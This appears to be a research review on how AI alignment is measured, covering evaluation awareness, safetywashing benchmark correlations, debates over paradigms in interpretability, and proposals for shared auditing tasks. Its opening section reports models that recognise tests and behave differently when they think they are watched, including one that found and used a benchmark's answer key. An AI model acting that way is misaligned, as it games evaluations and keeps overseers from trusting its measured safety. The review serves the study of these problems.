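Recent language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which a network that chooses between "is" and "are" cannot do. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects published cases. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. In other work, Anthropic's researchers found internal signs that a model recognised a test in about 26% of the problems from a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

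Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

$$\mathrm{ED} = P_T - P_D,$$

where $P_T$ is how often a behaviour occurs in settings that look like tests, and $P_D$ is how often it occurs in settings that look like ordinary use. Imagine that model A never misbehaves in test-like settings but does so 20% of the time in ordinary ones, while model B misbehaves 10% of the time in both. If an evaluator uses equal numbers of each setting and reports only the average, both models score 10%. Yet the differential is −20 percentage points for A and zero for B. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that no average of this kind can reveal the difference. If all the evaluator's cases look like tests, the result is worse, because A appears perfectly safe.

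It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour in practice. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments with conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues added or removed a model's reasoning about being tested, and this changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to open-weight models and found small effects at most.

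*SayDo* (2026) tests language models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. The episodes may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that suspicion made the model safer. In one episode, the model wrote in its reasoning that the test's designers might want it to refuse, then that they probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and it did so.

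### Safety scores that follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes another way a safety test can mislead. If more capable models automatically get better safety scores, a company can train a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

They gave each model a capability score, a weighted combination of its results on a dozen or so ordinary benchmarks, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then compared this ranking with the ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, it is

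$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety, then $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$, or 80%. These are some of the results for chat models, where a higher safety score is always better:

| Benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
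|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
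| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The first four safety benchmarks correlated more closely with capability than the capability benchmarks did with one another, which was 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were open to safetywashing. They asked designers of new benchmarks to report the correlation with capability and to look for measures that don't simply follow it.

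A property can correlate highly with capabilities and still be important. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit. Ren and colleagues argue that such a property will probably improve anyway, so safety researchers could spend their time better elsewhere. They also call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research. This is a much bigger claim, and correlations across 26 chat models from 2024 or earlier are poor evidence about arguments that concern far more capable systems. The figures may also be different for current models.

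Some later work has used these benchmarks more carefully. Wang and colleagues used MT-Bench, which Ren and colleagues had listed as an alignment benchmark, to check whether training had damaged a model's general abilities. *AuditBench* and *Pando* also avoid the original problem by giving every tool the same models to investigate, so nobody can score higher by using a more capable model.

Ren and colleagues give an example of why this helps. The Brier score measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, but it also rewards accuracy. Across language models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, so using it to rank models is misleading. It can still be fair for comparing two techniques on one model.

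Interpretability researchers had BLiMP to rank models and MIB to rank methods. Only the comparison of methods carries over well to alignment. When alignment tests rank models, a model can score better by being more capable or by behaving differently in tests. Rankings of auditing tools are much less exposed to these problems, but they don't show whether the best tool would work on a model that had learned to deceive without anyone planting the deception.

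### Does an early standard help a young field?

A field can adopt even a good test too early. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn argued that science normally proceeds under a paradigm, a shared framework that, among other things, gives researchers puzzles to solve. Before a field has one, rival schools keep starting again from the foundations, and researchers collect facts more or less at random. In Kuhn's account, researchers adopt a paradigm because it solves problems, so a committee can't create one by choosing a benchmark, even if an early standard seems useful because it gives everyone the same puzzle.

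Interpretability researchers don't agree on whether they have a paradigm. In July 2024 Daniel Tan argued in *mech interp lacks good paradigms* that researchers may lack the concepts to understand what they find. Tan imagines someone who has never heard of entropy and discovers a quantity that rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix. This person might well conclude that the quantity responds to two unrelated things, as interpretability researchers often conclude about a neuron.

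Less than a year later, *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) argued instead that the field does have a paradigm and has gone through two "waves" within it, the second of which is in crisis. Adam Shai replied that it was unfortunate that the field had inherited its approach from computational neuroscience, because brains have proved so hard to study that way.

If Tan is right, a standard test now could keep researchers measuring the wrong things. A standard could also tie them to a wave of research that is ending, if Sharkey is right. In 2024, for example, many researchers would have accepted sparse autoencoders as a standard tool, but a year later Mueller and colleagues found that plain neurons did better at locating known concepts. They needed a shared benchmark to show this, which is a reason to standardise the tests before the methods.

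Tests can also narrow a field. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) discusses an argument by Koch and Peterson that benchmarks turned AI research into a monoculture. Deep learning does well on benchmarks because larger models reliably score higher. Other approaches, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after about 2014. Koch and Peterson partly blame the benchmarks, though these approaches may also have faded because they worked less well.

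Andrew Gordon Wilson draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023). Deep learning had been unpopular, and many researchers changed their minds only after it produced striking results on ImageNet, an image benchmark they all understood. Both accounts could be right, because a shared test can help outsiders persuade a field and later make it hard for new outsiders to be heard.

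For alignment, the sensible compromise is to keep the format of the auditing game but continue to change the models. Szablewski and colleagues found that a tool that works well on models from one training method may fail on models from others, so the models need to change in any case.

### What to set up, and what it would cost

The interpretability record gives the most support to a shared task with a known answer. A second team used agreement sentences to overturn the first team's conclusion, and MIB's one model with a known circuit exposed a weakness in how researchers usually score circuits. Such tasks can take a lot of work, and they may attract few teams. *AuditBench* required 56 trained models and more than 11,000 investigations with 13 sets of tools, and only four teams entered the shared task based on MIB. Koch and Peterson, like other critics of benchmarks, would object that a shared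 task narrows research, and Szablewski and colleagues doubt that current model organisms are realistic enough for judging tools.

A replication track also has good support. Wang and colleagues found the damage in *Pando*'s models by returning to published work, and Giulianelli and colleagues checked the agreement results in the same way. Reviewing 20 replications at the Alignment Journal's rate of about \$3,000 a paper would cost about \$60,000, not including the experiments. The journal's editors don't plan to publish replications. A track would also miss studies of models that companies keep private.

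Requiring authors to search the earlier literature would take much less effort. Mechanistic researchers could have learned about control tasks from papers that were already public. But the rule would have to cover both academic databases and forums. Researchers who think dangerous AI is close may resent the delay, and the rule would burden newcomers most. Authors could also comply by citing papers they had barely read.

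The case for joint reviewer pools is more indirect. The best example is the debate about attention, where the two sides published at the same conferences. A reviewer from another community might notice a missing baseline or an effect on fairness. But good reviewers are already scarce, and Jha and colleagues would prefer separate tracks with specialists. Adding one outside reviewer per paper would take less reviewing effort than a full joint pool.

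Some of the best examples, such as Tal Linzen and Yonatan Belinkov, support funding people to work in both groups, though they are only examples. Each post costs at least a year's salary, and a funder may end up paying people who would have worked in both groups anyway. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have doubts about merging communities, but a few people moving between groups are unlikely to cause a merger.

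Michael Hanna's fellowship at Anthropic illustrates what the money can buy. It helped to produce *Circuit-Tracer*, which Zhong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University could then include in *Pando*. *Circuit-Tracer* gave no reliable benefit there, which a university team would have found much harder to discover without the fellowship.
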